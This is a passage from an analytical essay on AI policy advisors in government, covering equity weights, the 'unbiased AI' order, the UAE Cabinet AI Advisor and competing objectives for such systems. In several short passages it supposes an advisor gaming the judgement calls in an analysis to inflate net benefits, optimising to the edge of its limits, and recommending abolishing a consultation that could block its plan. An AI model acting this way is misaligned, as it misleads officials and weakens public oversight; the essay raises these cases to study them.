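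Supporters have a good argument for a more limited use of AI. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* recommends using AI to search the federal code for duplication and departures from statute, so that staff know where to look. The foundation also expects courts to strike down rules that are full of errors. Under this approach, whoever wants to repeal a rule still has to justify repealing it, whereas SweetREX's users had to argue for keeping it.

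#### What a court would see

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to base their rules on reasoned decisions. Jones and Ünel argue in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that nothing in the act bars agencies from using AI. A court would look at whether the agency considered the evidence, the alternatives and the significant comments in its final rule. But a judge who already doubted the agency's reasons might rule against it after learning that it had relied on AI without understanding the inputs.

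Jones and Ünel think an agency would be on firmer legal ground if AI proposed three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and officials chose one. That would satisfy a court more easily than it would protect the public, because the system may already have discarded all the good options, as in the river-budget example. An agency could guard against this by telling the system which kinds of options to include and by saving the options the system rejected.

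Challengers may never get that far. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed (abstract in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Courts also normally presume that officials have done their jobs properly.

Goodwin and Salem blame part of the secrecy on the way agencies buy AI. Under the usual rules for commercial products, the government gets roughly the same terms as any other customer, which makes it hard to demand information about training data. They want agencies to negotiate special contracts. But training data would be less useful for checking a cost-benefit analysis than the AI's instructions, inputs and answers, which an agency could keep itself.

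### Could an equity weight count as ideological?

The United States government has a policy on the values of the language models it buys. The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), which President Trump signed that July, aims to keep "ideological biases or social agendas" out of government AI. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*. The order makes an exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see.

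The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies these principles to purchasing. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The memo is due to expire in December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

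The order does not mention equity weights, but an official could plausibly apply it to them. It singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology, and the administration has revoked the version of Circular A-4 that allowed the weights. Viscusi objected that the weights reflected the views of President Biden's budget office, and someone could easily make the same objection to a model that uses them. The best reply is that equity weights depend on income, not on race or sex, and follow from the assumption that an extra dollar does less good for a richer person.

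That reply shows that the weights have an economic basis, but neither using a particular weight nor leaving the weights out is neutral. Suppose a rule costs households on the median income $100 million and gives households on half that income benefits they value at $50 million. The unweighted result is a net loss of $50 million. With the Green Book's weight of 2.5, it is a net gain of $25 million. The rule passes if the elasticity of marginal utility is above 1, so a model's analysis isn't neutral if it reports only one of the two results.

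A developer could defend the unweighted figure by pointing out that the 2003 Circular, now in force, has no equity weights. That is a good reason to use the figure for the official result, but it rests on the government's authority, so it would favour weights if a later government restored them. The order's exception suggests a better approach, in which the model applies a weight of 2.5 when an official asks for it and shows the unweighted result beside it. That should not breach the principle, though a developer who trained a model to apply the weight without telling anyone probably would.

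Enforcement is likely to miss the problem either way. Frazier and Reddie (2026) report in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* that agencies have no standard method for applying the principles. They cite tests by The Washington Post in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers to the vast majority. Tests like these would not detect an elasticity, because net benefits look like technical results whether or not they are weighted. Hickok (2026) adds that the memo lets suppliers evaluate their own models and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

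Frazier and Reddie propose comparing each model's reasoning with that of citizens chosen by lot, who would first study the facts of a case. They accept that such a panel would have little to offer on a technical matter like the ozone standard. The panel may be better suited to questions about equity weights, since people can judge how much more a pound should count in a poorer household without knowing toxicology.

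### The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor

On 2 September 2026 the United Arab Emirates launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, which brings 32 specialised AI agents into Cabinet meetings. Shinan (2026) reports in *Sheikh Mohammed unveils new AI-powered system for UAE Cabinet* that the agents will assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of policies and laws, compare proposals with international practice, and make recommendations "aligned with national priorities". Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter citing the prime minister's social media posts, adds that the system works with ministers around the clock and tracks whether their decisions take effect.

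Neither account includes weights, a discount rate or a way of combining the four kinds of effect. Suppose the Advisor scores two plans from 0 to 10:

| | Financial | Economic | Social | Environmental | Total, equal weights | Total, first two count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 41 |
| Plan B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 26 | 36 |

Plan B wins if the weights are equal, but Plan A wins if money counts twice as much. "National priorities" could justify either. Unless the government has published the weights elsewhere, outsiders cannot tell which priorities the Advisor applies, and ministers may not know either.

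The claimed results are also hard to assess. Middle East AI News says an earlier project sped up the drafting of laws by "up to 70 percent", but elsewhere in the same article it says the project was "designed" to do so. Even if drafting did become that much faster, this would not show that the laws were better.

Ministers have a strong reason to use the system. In April 2026 the government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years and judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the change, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. A minister who rejected the Advisor's recommendation for good reasons might look slow. The government could reduce that pressure by also recording how often ministers overrule the Advisor and whether they turn out to be right.

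### Compliance costs estimated by chatbots

AI can also supply numbers for an official analysis. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours a company would need to follow new rules. Two of the rules, from California, covered privacy risk assessments and automated decisions. The third, a proposed federal rule, would require developers of advanced AI to report to the government.

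| Hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 and 380 |

Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources. That is true of Claude and Grok, and of ChatGPT's estimates for later years, but ChatGPT's first-year estimates were below the official figure for federal reporting and mostly below it for automated decisions.

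The federal figure of 333 hours per company is also uncertain. The government estimated a total of 5,000 hours for "between zero and 15 companies", and Rinehart divided that total by 15. If only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's estimate.

Without data on what companies went on to spend, the comparison can't show which estimates were more accurate. Official estimates of paperwork have been wrong in both directions. Rinehart cites an audit that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The role assigned to the models may also have affected their estimates, since a compliance officer sees every task the rule creates and has little reason to play down the work. Asking the same models to answer as a regulator would show how much of the gap came from the prompt.

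Rinehart then converts the hours into money, and these totals appear to be about ten times too high. The official estimate for risk assessments is $207 million in the first year, followed by $31 million to $62 million a year. Over ten years at a 2% discount rate, that adds up to roughly $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion, but the article gives $4.4 billion to $7 billion. The chatbots' totals contain the same apparent error, so it does not affect the comparison. Anyone with the inputs can find this kind of mistake, but finding out whether a company needs 120 hours or 580 would require asking companies that have done the work.

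### Easier to scrutinise, or better at justifying itself?

Caputo thinks AI could make this kind of checking routine. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. American law has come to require more records and more explanation, but these have become hard to follow too. Revising the fine-particle limit, a single number, took three years and involved 700,000 comments. AI could find the assumptions a decision depends on and explain them in plain language.

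Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use, with its purpose, version and test results. Some model updates would count as changes to a rule and require a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI, rather than to expertise as such. The second change addresses a real danger, because an update could shift an advisor's implied value of a statistical life, and so reverse its advice on a borderline rule, without anyone at the agency deciding to change either.

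Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that an agency's published reasons may not be the ones behind its decision. If officials' incentives stay the same, better tools will produce better-looking justifications. Broughel argues that Caputo has described how government produces decisions but left out what officials are trying to maximise.

Broughel also expects AI to make some of the information that agencies rely on less reliable. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so agencies could treat it as a sign that the sender knew something and had something at stake. Now anyone can produce one with little effort. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, according to New York's attorney general. If agencies respond by ignoring comments, knowledgeable people will stop writing them.

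In a note published with the reply, Caputo accepts that greater capability may not bring accountability and that legal reforms are probably needed. But Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, which might change the incentives.

Neither Broughel nor Caputo has results from deployed systems to settle the matter. The older evidence favours Broughel, since Shapiro and Morrall found little relationship between fuller analyses and better rules. AI could also make it easier for an agency to run many analyses and publish only a favourable one. Suppose a rule has a true net benefit of −$100 million, and an agency runs 20 analyses with different plausible assumptions. If their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $50 million, there is a 37% chance that at least one will show a gain. Caputo's file would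 expose this selection only if it included the discarded analyses.

Outside checking works best on what an agency has published. An opponent's AI could find an arithmetic mistake whatever the agency's motives were, but would have much more trouble with a number the agency never estimated, such as the health benefits that the EPA has stopped pricing.

Broughel would hold agencies accountable for outcomes, which would avoid arguments about whether their stated reasons are sincere. But some outcomes are almost impossible to detect. Within a few years, auditors could find out whether the drinking-water rule had cost $600 million. They could not detect four fewer deaths a year in a population of 4 million, where about 35,000 people die each year and the total can easily vary by a hundred or more by chance. An agency judged on measured outcomes would be held responsible for the rule's costs but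 get no credit for the lives it saved.

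## Comparing possible objectives for an AI policy advisor

Judging policies by their outcomes requires someone to decide which outcomes count and how much. American law does not settle this. The US Constitution uses the phrase "general Welfare" twice, but Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that the Constitution, Congress and the Supreme Court have all left its meaning unclear. Economists fill the gap with their own social welfare functions. Manski calls his "pragmatic" because they combine guesses about society's values, evidence about people's preferences and mathematical convenience. He worries that such functions are often far from what people want.

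Alignment is the task of giving an AI system the right goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. An advisor that helped a transport department make a bad road project look good would be directly aligned but socially misaligned. A developer could try to prevent this by building in a view of the public good, but Korinek and Balwit write that "the supposed altruist would become a dictator" if that view were wrong.

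Five possible objectives deal with this problem in different ways:

| Objective | Who sets the values | What happens to omitted effects | How a citizen can contest the result | Main risk under strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise one social welfare function | Whoever writes the function | They count as zero | By challenging the function | The advisor sacrifices whatever the function omits |
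| Follow official guidance and report departures | The government | The advisor reports them if the guidance requires it | Through elections, consultations and courts | The advisor exploits choices the guidance leaves open |
| Report results under several values | Officials, within a range someone sets | Every version may omit them | By applying different values | Every version has the same blind spots |
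| Maximise welfare within fixed limits | Whoever sets the weights and limits | Only effects with a limit are protected | By showing that a policy breaches a limit | The advisor pushes people down to the limit |
| Match informed public judgement | A panel of citizens | The panel may never hear of them | By challenging the panel's evidence or reasons | The advisor imitates the panel's mistakes |

To compare them, suppose a city can improve its water supply by building a new river intake or by replacing old pipes. The intake would mainly serve prosperous suburbs but raise everyone's bills. It would also lower the river, a harm that nobody has priced. These are the yearly net benefits:

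| | Households on the median income | Households on half the median | Unweighted total | Total with Green Book weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River intake | $60 million | −$10 million | $50 million | $35 million |
| New pipes | $20 million | $15 million | $35 million | $57 million |

### Maximise one social welfare function

The simplest objective is a single formula that scores every policy. The advisor would recommend the intake if the formula used an elasticity of zero, and the pipes if it used the Green Book's 1.3.

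Some institutions already use a narrow version of this. In an earlier draft of *What is the General Welfare?* (2025), Manski describes how the body that recommends treatments for Britain's National Health Service compares them by the years of life they add, adjusted for quality using survey data on how people value different states of health. The task is limited, and people can inspect its objective. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a formula with three weighted terms, one of them the expected reduction in harm, to find promising policies that officials would then evaluate by existing methods. This use is also modest, although the weights still affect which policies officials would evaluate.

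#### When could a formula govern safely?

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, examine a much more ambitious version, in which the system makes the decisions itself. They define an agent as aligned only if it always takes actions that maximise expected future discounted social welfare:

expected value of W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, and each W is a power mean of everyone's welfare at one point in time, with an exponent q that sets how much inequality matters. If two people have welfare levels of 1 and 9, their mean is 5 when q is 1, 3 when q is 0, and close to 1 when q is very negative. If both have 4, their mean is 4 for any q. So q determines which of these two societies the objective ranks higher.

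A decision rule is "probably approximately aligned" if, with at least a chosen probability, its total welfare comes within a chosen distance, ε, of the best achievable total. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a computable rule of this kind exists if the system has an accurate enough model of how society responds to each action:

model error < ε² × (1 − γ)⁴ ÷ (8 × ΔW²)

ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

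The condition is extremely strict. If the designers accept a total within a tenth of ΔW of the best one and use a yearly γ of 0.97, the model's error must be below about one in a billion. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the forecast could then be off by only about 0.002 percentage points. Because W measures welfare, γ should reflect only pure time preference. The UK sets that rate at 0.5% a year, which lowers the permitted forecast error to about 0.00006 percentage points, so giving later people more weight makes the guarantee harder to obtain. The model must be this accurate for every action in every possible state of society, and no economic forecast is nearly that accurate.

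The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system with a worse model might still govern well, though without a guarantee. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such a system could be a primary tool for social decisions, since it would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

The proof also assumes that the same people exist throughout, that their interests never change, and that they can judge entire states of society. But a new railway can change where people live and what they want, and family policy can change who is born. The system could learn people's interests from a sample, but this works badly if the welfare function counts only the worst-off person. A survey of 600,000 people in a country of 60 million could have a 99% chance of missing that person.

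The assumption of a single discount factor is easier to relax. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives an efficient method for maximising total welfare when an AI agent acts for several people who discount the future at different rates. But adding up their discounted welfare gives patient people most of the influence over later years, just as Weitzman's averaging of economists' opinions gives low discount rates most of the weight in those years.

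Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues that AI systems maximise a single measurable objective while people have conflicting ones, so the public should control the objective democratically. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Position*, propose a framework for AI policy-making that includes voting on policy objectives. A vote would give the chosen objective more authority, but voters can leave things out too. The omitted-attributes theorem shows that a system that keeps maximising an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm.

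#### An impossibility theorem

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems should not have a single complete ranking of outcomes at all. His argument uses theorems from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible conditions contradict each other:

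- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make an outcome worse.
- If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, a fully equal population of the same size is at least as good, even at a welfare level only slightly above that of the badly off.
- If everyone in an equal population is better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the equal population is better.
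- Some population with very high, equal welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

Starting with 1,000 people who have excellent lives, the conditions lead round in a circle:

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | |
| 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 2 | The original people gain, and the added lives are worth living |
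| 100,000 people at 2 | 200,000 | 2 | Welfare is equal |
| 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 | 3 | Everyone gains |
| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | Excellent lives are better than barely worthwhile ones |

The fourth population is strictly better than the third, so the conditions imply that the first population is better than itself. Any consistent ranking must reject at least one step. A system that maximised total welfare would reject the last step and rank 100,000 barely worthwhile lives above 1,000 excellent ones. A system that maximised average welfare would reject the first step.

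Eckersley would instead make the objective uncertain. The system could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare, but he proves that at least two steps in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Alternatively, the system could assign a probability to each comparison. In a circle of four steps, at least one condition must then have a 25% or higher probability of being violated. The system could recommend an option if it was clearly more likely to be best than the runner-up, and otherwise ask a person.

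One reply is that most policies never raise the problem. The city's choice between the intake and the pipes will hardly change how many people exist, so officials do not need a theory of population size. Eckersley counters that smaller decisions already involve similar tensions, for example when a health system trades length of life against quality of life and fertility. That is true, but the theorem has little bearing on choices where the same people exist either way, and matters much more for policies on extinction risk or birth rates.

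Another reply is to accept one of the unattractive conclusions, as some philosophers do. Eckersley considers this irresponsible while people disagree so widely about which one to accept. But a government that has to make a population policy will violate one of the conditions, whether or not it says so. Asking a person does not remove the contradiction either, because an official who faced the four comparisons a month apart could approve every step and return to the option they started with.

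Learning the objective from people's choices would not help if the result were still a complete ranking. Korinek and Balwit, citing Eckersley, propose that AI systems follow only the comparisons on which society broadly agrees, such as those that most people accept about saving lives being good and discriminating against minorities being bad. Rights can express some of this agreement while leaving other questions open. But a country will usually agree on less than a small community, and the city's residents may well disagree about the intake and the pipes. If they do, the advisor would have to leave the choice to officials.

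Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly will not. An advisor has fewer ways to disempower others than an agent that acts directly, but it could still recommend abolishing a consultation that might block its preferred plan.

### Follow the official guidance and report departures

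An advisor that followed official guidance would take its values from people who have the authority to set them. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 has no equity weights, so an advisor following it would favour the intake by $15 million in its main estimate. Under the Green Book, analysts can show the unweighted result alongside an equity-weighted one, which favours the pipes by $22 million. Official US values have changed after an election, and the advisor's answer could change with them.

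This objective is closest to direct alignment. It is socially aligned only as far as the guidance takes account of everyone affected, and reporting departures from the guidance does not correct for anyone it omits. If the guidance leaves out people abroad, an advisor that follows it has no departure to report. The same is true if a government rewrites the guidance to exclude an effect, although comparing it with the previous version would reveal the change.

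Citizens have more ways to contest this objective than the others. They can read the guidance, respond to consultations, vote out the government, and sometimes challenge a decision in court. But Eckersley's argument applies to rigid bureaucracies as well as to AI. He says the same impossibility theorems apply to the value of a statistical life and to the quality-adjusted life years used in British health policy. Officials cope partly because the guidance lets them use judgement when the formula gives an absurd result.

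The same freedom becomes a weakness when a system optimises hard. If an analysis involves ten judgement calls, and each can raise or lower the net benefit by $5 million, an advisor could produce results $100 million apart while following every rule. Rewarding it for finding policies with high net benefits would teach it to make all ten calls in the direction that raises the total. Officials could prevent much of this by requiring it to commit to its choices before it calculates any results and to treat all options the same way.

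### Show where the ranking changes

Manski quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's view that economists may properly study the consequences of various value judgments, whether or not they share them. An advisor could do the same. For the city, it would report that the intake is better if the elasticity is below about 0.68 and the pipes are better if it is above. Combining that with a range of values for the unpriced harm to the river, and assuming that households on the median income bear it, gives this picture:

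| Elasticity | No harm to the river | Harm of $10 million a year | Harm of $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intake by $15 million | Intake by $5 million | Pipes by $5 million |
| 0.5 | Intake by $5 million | Pipes by $5 million | Pipes by $15 million |
| 1.3 | Pipes by $22 million | Pipes by $32 million | Pipes by $42 million |

The table shows that anyone who accepts one of the official elasticities can choose the pipes without knowing what the river is worth, but someone who rejects equity weights still has to decide whether the harm exceeds $15 million a year.

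The city has to settle the harm to the river and the elasticity in different ways. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) treats the definition of social welfare as a matter of values, separate from what people know about a policy's consequences. With better research, the city could find out how many fish the intake would kill and drop some columns from the table, but it could not choose a row by studying the river.

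#### Does a menu invite officials to pick the convenient answer?

An official who already wants the intake can choose the first row and call it the traditional method. In his earlier draft, Manski similarly warns that experts sometimes choose a welfare function because it justifies a policy they already favour.

A single official value, like the discount rate that Freeman and Groom recommend, prevents officials from picking whichever value is convenient, but it also hides how much depends on that value. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals pass under every defensible value, 40 fail under every one, and 20 depend on which value officials use. Officials who can choose from a menu of defensible values can change the result for only those 20. A single value would settle those 20 as well, but nobody would know which proposals they were.

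The city could get most of the benefit of both approaches by using one official value for its headline result, setting the range for the other values before anyone sees the results, and requiring officials to give a public reason when they depart from the headline result. It could also record the values used in each decision, so that anyone could ask why a mayor used an elasticity of zero for the intake and 1.4 for a housing scheme the following month. A determined mayor could still be inconsistent, but the inconsistency would be harder to hide.

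Evidence and argument can narrow the range of defensible values, but eventually someone with authority has to set it. Manski's draft describes a version of this problem. If people disagree about how to combine their preferences, a planner could ask them which method they prefer, but would then need another rule to combine their answers.

A menu of results under different elasticities and discount rates also offers little protection against strong optimisation, because varying the weight on an effect helps only if the analysis includes that effect. An advisor could search thousands of policies for ones that score well across the whole range. If none of the versions counted harm to a river, the advisor could recommend draining it and describe the plan as robust.

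### Maximise welfare within fixed limits

Another way to protect people is to place some results off limits. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) would maximise a weighted sum of benefits minus harms, subject to law, rights, safety and other binding constraints. The framework rules out any decision that breaches a constraint, however large its benefits. It also treats the weights as governance decisions that accountable authorities should document, approve and review.

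In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) derive rules of this kind for AI systems whose decisions affect many people. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of an outcome. A list of numbers, which they call the system's impact, can then summarise all its decisions, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. A limit on harm to a person or group rules out some possible impacts, and standard optimisation methods can find the best of those that remain.

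Their main result about limits is that a limit works like an extra weight on the people it protects. Suppose the city can build part of each project, and officials require that low-income households not lose overall. Without equity weights, the best mix that meets this limit is 60% of the intake and 40% of the pipes. Low-income households break even and the others gain $44 million. Counting each low-income dollar as $1.60 would make the intake and the pipes equally good, so the limit has the same effect as using a weight of 1.6 and choosing the mix at which low-income households break even. Requiring low-income households to gain $1 million would reduce the total net benefit by $600,000.

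Officials who say they reject equity weights but set a limit to protect poor households have still chosen a weight, and the advisor can report what it is. The limit adds nothing to the usual weight if it makes no difference, and adds more as it becomes harder to meet.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, maximising total welfare and standard training on human ratings each left some people worse off than if the system had chosen between answers at random. With a harm limit, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare declined as the limit became stricter. A small number of people whose limits were binding accounted for that decline.

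The paper also finds that the standard training method implicitly weights people's preferences. Under the paper's assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect as a system that picks one rater at random for each question and follows that person's choice. The company that recruits the raters therefore influences whose preferences count, whether or not it intends to.

#### What the limits leave out

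The guarantees cover only the features in the model. If the model has no feature for the river, people who care about the river can lose a great deal without their loss breaching any limit. Group limits can also hide losses within a group. Low-income households in the city might break even overall because half of them gained $10 million in total and the other half lost the same amount.

Several limits can be impossible to meet together. If officials also required the city's other households to gain at least $50 million, no mix of the two projects would meet every limit. More data would not resolve the conflict in Manski's example, where a treatment cures 80% of patients in one group and 40% in another. Treating everyone produces unequal cure rates, and equalizing the rates requires treating only half of the first group, so officials cannot guarantee both equal treatment and equal results.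 Manski complains in his draft that philosophers who put rights before welfare rarely explain which right should take priority over another. Without such a ranking, an advisor will find no feasible option when its limits conflict.

When an advisor optimises strongly, its plans tend to land exactly on the limits it is given. In the city's mix, low-income households receive exactly the minimum and everybody else receives all of the gain. If forecast errors are equally likely in either direction, a plan forecast to land exactly on a limit has a 50% chance of breaching it. The advisor therefore needs a safety margin that reflects how unreliable its forecasts are.

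Berdoz and Wattenhofer include such a margin in their fallback proposal. Any AI system can suggest actions, but a filter blocks those that might lead to a state where even the best later decisions could not keep expected welfare above a minimum. If the model of society is poor, the margin becomes so large that the filter blocks every action. That would be tolerable for an advisor, since officials could still decide without its advice, but they might soon switch the filter off.

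Limits give citizens something definite to contest. A household can show that its losses exceed a published cap much more easily than it can show that an elasticity should be 1.4. But Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and limits concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be.

### Match informed public judgement

Frazier and Reddie would have citizens set the standard, an approach they call public reasoning fidelity. Randomly selected panels would study hypothetical cases in a field such as policing or immigration, then give their decisions and reasons. AI models would receive the same material. When buying AI, the government would significantly favor the model that most closely matched the panel. A model would get less credit if it reached the panel's answer through reasoning the panel rejected.

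On technical questions, a committee that includes experts would assemble the facts and explain the competing arguments, but the panel would make the judgement. A new federal commission would run the process. To protect the commission from political capture, no party could hold more than a bare majority of its seats, and members would serve staggered six-year terms. The test cases would stay secret until the models had been tested.

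For the water project, the committee might explain who would gain from the intake, who would pay and what could happen to the river. The panel could then judge how much the losses of poorer households should count. But the panel would not know about any harm the committee left out, and it could not include people not yet born.

Frazier and Reddie themselves worry that the method rewards similarity rather than quality. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, suppose each of 100 cases has one correct answer out of two, and the panel gets 80 right. A model that gets 95 right can match the panel on at most 85 cases, so it would score lower than a model that gave the panel's answer every time, including its 20 mistakes. Keeping the cases secret stops developers from memorising the answers, but not from training a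 model to reason as a panel would.

They also recognise that an average can misrepresent a divided public, so on polarised issues they would instead test whether a model can present each side's reasoning fairly. That amounts to reporting results under several values.

People who know that their answers will shape an advisor may also exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a simple vote on each question removes this incentive. But such a vote ignores how much people care. If a policy would give 51 people $1 each and cost 49 others $100 each, the majority would approve it, even though the group would lose $4,849 overall.

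These weaknesses make public judgement better suited to checking an advisor than to training one. Each year, a panel could examine a sample of the advisor's recommendations and identify those whose reasons people found unacceptable. Officials might still have good reasons to disagree with the panel, such as a legal duty or technical evidence. Frazier and Reddie accept this and mainly want such disagreements to be public.

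### What developers already ask of their models

Whichever objective a government chooses, a general-purpose model will already have instructions from its developer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says its model, Claude, should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society. It also says Claude should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic has instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to state opposing views convincingly.

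The constitution lists values for Claude to weigh when they conflict, including individual wellbeing, equal treatment, political freedom, the welfare of animals and the benefits of innovation. They are in no particular order and have no numerical weights. An unweighted list suits conversations, where the right balance depends on the case, but it would not be enough for a city to choose between water projects.

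OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. A user can change both defaults, so a city official could ask for the strongest case for the intake and receive a one-sided document. That document would be useful for preparing for a debate but misleading as an impact analysis.

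For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its rules, the Model Spec. They largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of those they disagreed with. This resembles Frazier and Reddie's proposal, except that OpenAI itself decided which changes to adopt.

The two companies' rules about balance fit best with an advisor that reports results under several values. However, the rules do not supply the range of values and cannot produce a single ranking of a thousand policies. A government that adds its own weights or limits must also watch for changes to the developer's rules. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* points out that Anthropic's document does not specify who must approve amendments, whereas a citizen who objects to a change in the Green Book knows that the Treasury made it.
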